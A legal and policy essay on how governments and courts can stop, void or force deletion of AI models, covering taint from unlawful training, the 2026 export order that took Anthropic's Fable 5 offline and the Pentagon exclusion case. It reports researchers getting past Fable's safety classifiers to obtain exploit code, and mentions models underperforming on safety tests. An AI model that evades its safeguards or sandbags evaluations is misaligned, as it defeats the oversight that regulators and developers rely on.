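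Courts are less suspicious of penalties after publication than of prior restraints. Free speech law therefore gives legislators a reason to act after a release, although the danger of open weights is a reason to act before it. *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board* (1991) suggests that voiding a release would still raise free speech problems, even though the developer would remain free to publish and lose only its contracts. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that let criminals publish books about their crimes but diverted the income to victims, because the law burdened speech on the basis of its content.

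Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that transparency laws, which force AI companies to disclose information, may also violate the First Amendment. They describe California as an early test case.

### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez reviewed forty instruments from several parts of the world, including statutes, regulations, international declarations, technical standards and company policies. He recorded whether each contains a binding requirement to stop, meaning that an official can order a halt, a company must carry one out, or a developer must build in the means of stopping. He also recorded what would stop, whether a running system, a service, sales of a product, or the development or deployment of a model.

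Only seven of the laws provided any binding way to stop an AI system or model: the EU AI Act, California's SB 942, two Chinese regulations, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's AI law. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident there, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. In China, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. Of these powers, only the one in Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model itself rather than to systems built on it.

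The count depends on his coding rules. He left out laws on older activities such as driving, even where AI now does the driving, and laws that ban a particular output. He also left out measures that cut off a single user but not others. SB 942 is hard to reconcile with that last rule, because it stops one licensee and leaves the system running for all the others. Someone else might count six, but binding stops would still be rare.

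Perez also found the existing provisions incomplete. An AI agent can keep working after its developer stops the model, because the agent's program may run on another company's server and still have instructions to carry out. He lists six places where someone could intervene, and no instrument in force covers three of them: the servers, the chips and the power supply. None of these instruments fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what records they should keep, or when the system may restart. In most cases, the decision to stop also depends on what the developer or the company using the system knows and chooses to report.

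None of the seven makes a release void, as Perez describes them. But he was looking for powers to halt a system and wouldn't have counted a rule that a release has no legal effect, so such a rule could exist without appearing in his survey.

General contract law can also void a transaction when an AI statute doesn't say whether it is valid. Vietnam's Civil Code, like Germany's, voids transactions that violate a legal prohibition, which could include the sale of a forbidden model. China's Civil Code has a similar rule, with exceptions, but it covers breaches of national laws and of regulations issued by the central government's cabinet. The 2023 rules on generative AI rank below both because the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued them. A Chinese customer's contract for an AI service might therefore remain valid even if the service is suspended for breaking those rules.

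## Whether unlawful training makes the model unlawful

Hardly any AI statute covers what happens to a model trained unlawfully. Courts and regulators have still had to address the question, because companies have trained models on personal data they had no right to use and built libraries of pirated books.

Taint is the idea that if a model was trained unlawfully, the model itself, or its later use, is unlawful too. Suppose a baker steals flour and makes bread with it. He is guilty of theft whatever happens next, but it is a separate question whether he may sell the bread, or whether a customer who knows about the theft may eat it.

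It isn't necessarily illegal to keep running a model whose release is void. But if unlawful training taints the model itself, anyone who runs it may be committing a new violation, even if they had no part in the training. Taint therefore appeals to legislators who worry about copies outside the developer's control, and alarms anyone who has built a business on someone else's model.

The rulings and orders below concern privacy and copyright. They show how authorities think about unlawfully trained models, but a court would have to reason by analogy to apply them to a developer that broke a safety limit.

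### Three scenarios for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground, such as consent, for every use of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce it. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) considers how a developer's lack of a legal ground for training a model affects the model's later use. The opinion guides the national authorities but doesn't bind the courts.

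Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, trains a model on messages from a patients' forum without any legal ground, and the model can produce some of the patients' names and illnesses.

If Alder deploys the model itself, the illegality of the training may carry over to the deployment. Once an authority orders Alder to delete the patients' data, Alder can no longer use those data in the deployed model. Without such an order, the authority must consider whether training and deployment had separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal ground for training affects deployment. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that requires weighing their interests against those of the people concerned. The unlawful training counts against Alder in that weighing, for instance because the patients wouldn't expect a chatbot to contain their data.

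If Brook, the cloud company, buys a copy of the model and deploys it, Brook has to show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB expects Brook to have checked where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach and whether an authority or court had already found a violation. The check must be more thorough when the risk to the patients is greater. Some AI providers have to sign a declaration under the EU AI Act that their system complies with data protection law, but that declaration isn't conclusive, so Brook can't rely on it alone.

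The result is different if Alder makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The chance of extracting a patient's data from the weights, or of getting them through ordinary questions, must then be insignificant. The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the unlawful training doesn't affect its use. If Brook's customers later type in their own personal data, the GDPR covers those data, but the earlier violation still doesn't count against Brook. Alder would have to prove that the model is anonymous, because the EDPB won't accept a bare assertion. (Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data at all, so that unlawful training could never affect their use.)

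Alder can still face penalties for the training, even if the model is now anonymous. An authority can fine Alder, restrict its processing for a time, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If Alder can't separate that part, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The authority must consider whether such an order would be proportionate, given the risk to the patients, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and the cost and difficulty of complying. It can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB mentions in a footnote that Italy has a stricter rule, under which nobody may use personal data processed in breach of data protection law.

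In these scenarios, illegality carries over to deployment only if the personal data are still in the model. If a developer exceeds a limit on computing, the model may keep any abilities it gained from the extra computing, much as it may keep personal data. By analogy, the violation should affect deployment unless the developer can prove that the model is no more dangerous than a lawfully trained one. That would be hard to prove, since models can perform below their ability on safety tests.

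### American orders to delete algorithms

The FTC has made several companies delete algorithms as well as data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make wrongdoers hand over their profits.

| Company | What the FTC accused it of | What it had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users of its photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, and face-recognition models developed with users' photos | No fine |
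| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collecting data from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms derived from them | $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Using face recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, so that staff wrongly accused customers | Customers' images, and algorithms developed with them | Five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance |

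Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images and algorithms they held. An order about AI could usefully require Alder to make the same demand of Brook.

All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could order deletion over a company's objection. The systems were also small and specialised. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a new face-recognition model that didn't use its app users' data. A frontier developer couldn't replace its model nearly as easily and would have much more reason to go to court.

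In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The order hadn't required Rytr to delete a model, but the decision to set it aside suggests that the FTC would now be slower to demand deletion.

### Lyrics in the weights, photographs in the training

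Two courts ruled on copyright in trained models in November 2025, a week apart, and seemed to disagree.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the copies counted even though they consisted of numbers that nobody can read.

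In *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, Smit (2026) defends this result by comparing the model to a player piano. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll wasn't a copy of a song, because people couldn't read music from the holes in the paper. An international copyright treaty gave composers rights over such recordings the same year. Smit argues that a model can likewise hold a copy that people can perceive only with a machine. This seems right for lyrics that a model reproduces almost word for word. But a piano roll holds little besides its song, while estimates of how much training data models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

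OpenAI couldn't rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The Munich court thought the exception covered copies made for training, but not copies that remained in the model.

In a London lawsuit, Getty Images accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it had taken place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. British law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

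Smit stresses how narrow this claim was. Getty accepted that the weights didn't contain any of its photographs, but argued that the way Stability had made the weights was enough to make the model an infringing copy. The judge rejected this argument, which relied almost entirely on taint, and held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce a work isn't an infringing copy of it, even if its training involved copying.

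The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court found the models unlawful because of what they contained, while the London court refused to find a model unlawful merely because of how it was made. Neither ruling would help a regulator much if a developer's only offence was using too much computing power, because only the way the model was made would be illegal.

Both rulings came from courts of first instance. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Munich ruling was also open to appeal. GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an AI music company. According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), the songs included "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and the court forbade Suno to use certain songs. Suno also has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).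 The ban therefore covered particular songs, not everything Suno's model could do.

*Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, may not give the EU the final answer that Smit expected from it. On 3 November 2026, an advocate general, who advises the EU's highest court before it rules, recommended that the court reject both questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of them.

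Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves copying protected works, though he warns that some of his views are provisional. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he considers training usually lawful under the data mining exception, as long as the developer doesn't take works from obviously illegal sources or ignore an owner's refusal. If the Court of Justice agrees, the legality of training in the EU will depend heavily on where the developer got its data.

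### What Anthropic had to destroy

An American judge had already ruled separately on getting the data and training on them. Several authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, which American copyright law permits. But Anthropic had also downloaded 7 million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

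Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model.

One shouldn't read too much into the terms of a settlement, because each side gives things up to avoid a trial. The authors had also lost the argument about training, so they were unlikely to get an order against the models. Still, this was an enormous copyright settlement, and it left the models unchanged.

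### An export rule that follows the thing

American export law comes closer to treating an item itself as tainted by a violation. Under General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, use or repair an item covered by the rules if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A company that knows a chip was smuggled can therefore break the law by using it, even if it had no part in the smuggling.

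A buyer who is aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing about it, so a buyer can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking this rule, because Huawei had probably designed or made them in violation of US export controls. The department can also permit dealings with an item involved in a violation, so an honest buyer may still be able to use it lawfully.

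The rule applies less clearly to a model than to a chip. If Alder trained its model on smuggled chips, Alder would break the rule again each time it knowingly used them. But Alder could then move the weights to lawful chips, and the rule doesn't obviously cover a model just because it was trained on smuggled ones. Export law also generally excludes software that its maker has published for anyone to download, so it would largely not cover open weights.

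A legislature could write a similar rule for models, forbidding anyone to host, sell or run a model once they know that a regulator has found its training unlawful. Brook would have to turn off its private copy when the regulator published its finding, even if Alder did nothing. A site that hosts open weights for download would have to remove them. People who had already saved a copy at home could break the rule, but they would find it harder to rent the computing power to run a very large model.

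Under the knowledge requirement, a hospital that used Alder's model before the finding would have done nothing wrong, and it would know from a public register when it had to stop. When a company deploys another company's model, the EDPB similarly pays special attention to violations that an authority or court has already established.

### Can a developer cure unlawful training afterwards?

Developers often respond to complaints about training by changing what the model produces. They can filter its answers or use "machine unlearning", which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular training examples. In April 2026, a group of researchers based mainly at the University of Tokyo argued that none of this can cure unlawful training.

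Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assume the best possible case for the developer, in which the repaired model gives every answer to every prompt with exactly the same probability as a model that never saw the disputed data. They say the developer is still liable, because it infringed copyright when it copied the works. Repairing the model may reduce the penalty, just as returning stolen goods may reduce a thief's sentence, but it does not undo the infringement.

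They add that the weights may themselves be an unlawful copy. A filter only stops the copied text from reaching the user, and someone with the weights may still be able to extract it. They also point out that a developer can break a contract or a website's terms even when copyright law allows the training.

Finally, Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer that takes data without paying saves the cost of a licence and gets to market sooner. If a court only makes it delete the original files, it keeps the model and most of the benefit. They therefore want courts to take away the gains and, in some cases, to extend the remedy to the model itself. They recommend that developers save copies of a model throughout training, so that they can go back to the last version before the unlawful data went in and continue training on clean data.

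The paper is right that a later repair can't erase past liability, and much of its argument needs only this point about breach. But a thief who has returned a car remains guilty, while its owner can drive it without doing anything wrong. Showing that a repaired model is still unlawful to use likewise requires a further argument about the model as it is now.

Their claim about copies in the weights could supply one, but it is much stronger against filters than against perfect unlearning. A filter leaves the lyrics in the file. If unlearning left a model that behaved just like one that had never seen the lyrics, no prompt could extract them, and it would be hard to say what the remaining copy consisted of. Real unlearning is far from perfect, so this is a weakness in the theory more than a defence a developer could use today.

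They also cite Judge Alsup's treatment of the pirated library in support, but don't mention that he held the training itself to be fair use. They answer other developers' fair use arguments mainly by saying that AI models compete with the works they learned from. Alsup wasn't persuaded by that argument and compared it to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Another American judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected that comparison, so the question remains open in the United States.

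The strongest reason not to destroy an unlawfully trained model is proportionality. Nine songs are a minute part of what OpenAI's models trained on, and destroying a model over them would punish the company far beyond the harm to the songwriters. German copyright law rules out destroying infringing copies when that would be disproportionate, and it requires courts to consider the legitimate interests of third parties. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American judges can also refuse an injunction even when they find infringement.

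Good-faith users are the third parties with the most to lose. The hospital couldn't have inspected Alder's training data, so a court might give it some months to switch, as Canada's Supreme Court gave Manitoba time to translate its laws. These concerns matter less when the model is dangerous. Leaving nine lyrics in circulation for six months harms some songwriters slightly, but a model that can help people make biological weapons may do terrible damage in that time.

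Another remedy, between a fine and destruction, is to delay the model's release. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite an American trade secrets case in which the court approved an injunction to cancel out the defendants' "head start". A regulator could treat Alder, which used three times its permitted computing, in the same way. If the largest lawful training runs grow fourfold each year, a threefold excess gives Alder a lead of about nine and a half months (12 × log 3 ÷ log 4). Forbidding release for that long would remove the lead and leave the model intact. The delay would be suitable only if the model would be safe to release at the end, and it would be useless if Alder had already published the weights.

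### Checking that a model is gone

When a developer is ordered to delete a model, outsiders can't easily confirm that it has done so. A developer saves many copies of a model during training and may have others in backups, on rented machines and with business partners. Watching someone erase one file doesn't prove there are no more. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement. Because a false statement is a crime, the company had a good reason to tell the truth, but the FTC was still relying largely on its word.

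Derivative models, which developers make from an earlier model, are even harder to recognise. A regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the forbidden file, a short code computed from its contents, but changing a single weight changes an ordinary fingerprint completely. A fine-tuned model usually has weights close to those of the original, so an expert with both files could spot the connection. After a successful deletion, there may be no original left to compare. The regulator would have to keep a sealed copy, or at least enough measurements for a comparison, even though it had declared the model too dangerous to exist.

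Distillation leaves even less evidence. If Alder trained a smaller model on the forbidden model's answers before deleting it, the two models could have entirely different sizes and structures. The smaller model might repeat some of the original's peculiar phrases or mistakes, but it could have learned those from text on the internet. Alder's records of what it trained, and on which data and machines, would be much better evidence, but Alder controls them.

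Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence they need to stop an AI system. The same right would help them verify a deletion, provided it covered training logs, storage records and the developer's other models. The authority would need this access before ordering deletion, because a developer that knows the order is coming has time to copy the model and alter the records.

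## Releases that were stopped, and harms that were not

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer has deleted a model, but users notice at once when a model goes offline. Anthropic's users noticed on the evening of 12 June 2026, when the company switched off its two most capable models because of a US government order.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Perez explains that they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and sent any about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

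At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had to apply for approval before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

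Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

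Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said it knew of no harm from any bypass. It argued that nobody can make a model fully resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

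Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking it to lift the restrictions.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June a second letter let listed US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but left Fable restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government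 earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

### Is using a model an export?

The government didn't publish the first letter, but Bloomberg published its text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited two provisions, although Perez's article still describes its legal basis as unstated. One provision lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that particular exports need approval because they might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

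Lawyers call these "is informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

The main legal difficulty is that people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites Commerce Department advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

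The government could respond that foreign users could distil the model, so giving them access might amount to giving them the technology. Rozenshtein adds that a dangerous answer from the model might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, cyberattack tools. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. It also points out that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the US excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

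The essay seems right about ordinary users. The government has a better case about foreign employees who handle the weights, since Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it never tested any of this in court.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for new controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

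### What the order changed

The order was a conduct rule because it forbade Anthropic to keep giving foreigners access without approval, under threat of a penalty. It didn't void the release of 9 June or cancel any contracts.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5 model", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). So Legion believed that its contract was still in force. It wanted the judge to set aside the government's order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. If Lutnick had no power to issue the order, it resembled the void bonds in Shelby County.

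For the nineteen days the order lasted, Legion was about as badly off as if its contract had been void. Contract law often excuses a company that a government order prevents from performing, so Legion would probably have struggled to win damages from Anthropic. Voiding the contracts alone, however, would not have taken Fable offline.

The order worked quickly because one company, Anthropic, controlled access to Fable and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services, and Anthropic had to restore access on each separately, but the government needed to write only to Anthropic.

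If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter would have arrived three days later, when the copies could no longer be recalled, and Fable might have fallen outside export law as published software. The new classifier would not have helped either, because it worked only on the hosted service.

Other companies' open-weight models stayed available throughout. One of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its leading models. The order cut off access to the exploit code only for Fable's users.

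It also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. According to an article on Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers abroad to use open weights. Both companies had something to sell, so their statements are poor evidence of how many customers switched. But the incentive is real, and it pushes people towards open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

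This one case shows that a government can get a hosted frontier model taken offline in an evening without voiding its release. It doesn't show whether Fable was dangerous, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with it in those nineteen days. It also doesn't show that the next developer would obey, especially one that thought it could win in court.

### The delay OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

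OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, or the release to start with only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

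Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Those agreements gave nobody the power to block a release. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the launch would have been valid and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful.

But two weeks earlier the government had taken the best model from OpenAI's main competitor off the market, and OpenAI surely noticed. It's impossible to know how much that affected its decision. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, and it may have thought a short delay was sensible for a model with strong hacking abilities.

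### Do developers now need approval?

Several commentators concluded that the government was in effect controlling the release of models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the weekend after the order, argued that the government had wanted Fable offline for everyone and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve this. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed ten days earlier. After the GPT-5.6 request, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed that events had confirmed its author's earlier prediction of an involuntary approval system.

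Adam Conner makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step amounts to an approval system but argues that together they do: the order against Anthropic, the request to OpenAI, the "green light" in July, and a voluntary framework that the administration reportedly finished in August and declined to publish. In October he was still asking which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). He fears that a president could use a secret process to favour political allies, for instance by giving one party's campaign early access to a new model.

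The best evidence for this view is Kessler's answer in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler made a polite but public threat, replying that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully create a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The prediction about speed is too confident, given that Fable was off for nineteen days and no judge restored it. But the legal argument does weaken the threat, because a developer willing to sue might win.

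No general rule required approval either. Anthropic broke no law by releasing Fable on 9 June without approval, which it needed only once the letter arrived. In a real approval system, a developer would know in advance which models were covered, whom to ask and how long an answer would take. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions "shadow AI policy", which seems more accurate to me than "system".

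Two cases in one month are also a small sample, and both involved hosted models with advanced hacking abilities from companies that already worked closely with the government. Such a developer would be reckless to release a much stronger model without asking first, so approval has become a practical requirement for those few companies, though not a legal one. A release without approval is neither void nor a breach until a letter arrives, and the threat of one means little to a foreign developer or to anyone who has already published the weights.

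### Losing government work

The government has also punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon made it the first American company to be labelled a supply-chain risk.

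The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains what an agency can do after labeling a supplier a risk. Under a 2018 statute, the agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and can bar its other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. Claude remains lawful to release, and private customers can still use it. The government can enforce these restrictions without Anthropic's cooperation because it only has to buy from someone else.

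On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

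On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The objection is serious because almost every software supplier controls what its product will do. On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided on the request, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case.

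In August, a California court had ruled against the Pentagon over a parallel designation imposed under a second law. Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", in the words of Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling didn't remove the exclusion under the 2018 statute, which only the D.C. Circuit can review and which remains in force for now.

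Anthropic lost this work because it insisted on limits, not because it broke any, but the case shows how a legislature could impose the same consequence on a developer that exceeded a limit on training. The penalty would hurt a company with large government contracts but have little effect on one that sells to consumers.

| Measure | What Anthropic or OpenAI could no longer do | What happened to the model | What happened to private contracts |
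|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Give foreigners access without approval | Offline for everyone, then restored in stages | Not void, but customers lost access |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | Nothing, legally | About 20 partners at first, then a broad launch | No effect on their validity |
| Supply-chain designation | Supply the Pentagon, directly or through its contractors | Stayed available to everyone else | No effect outside Pentagon work |

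### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The three measures drew attention partly because they were unusual. Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

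Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez fixed the questions before the models began. He fixed the rules for settling disagreements after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set.

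He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of those, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
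| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The private decisions include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. Only 13 of the court orders rested on private law, which includes contract and claims for injury. That is about 1 per cent of all the incidents, which is a reason to doubt that customers suing over void contracts will keep dangerous models offline.

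Perez then asked what was missing in the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system. In 340, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible, but someone would first have had to create the means. He judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

Legal authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of the economic cases but only 20 per cent of the physical ones. It was the missing element in 14 per cent of cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A new power to order a halt would therefore do little to prevent many physical harms unless engineers also built a way to carry out the order. The agentic figure is based on only 35 incidents, though, and of the 30 with a technical gap, six involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles and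 robots.

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some agreement would occur by chance, especially when most answers are "nothing stopped it". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement. It was only 0.32 for feasibility.

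Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. The finding that most systems were not stopped can still hold despite errors of this size, and settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent. The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and he classed all deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because he thought the main things missing were a duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thought the main obstacle was technical would get a very different total.

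That rule may also explain why he found no incident that was impossible to stop even in principle. Many deepfakes come from image generators that people run on their own computers, and some copies would keep running whatever new legal duty was imposed.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often dangerous AI goes unchecked. The database collects things that went wrong, so it misses many systems that somebody quietly stopped before they did harm. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. He recorded no stop for the security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

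Most of these incidents involve false or harmful information, and the developers had usually broken no rule on training or release, so the counts can't show whether voiding a forbidden release would have prevented harm. The Fable order came too late to be included in the May data. A later edition might also omit it, because the database lists only harms and near harms, and Anthropic knew of none.
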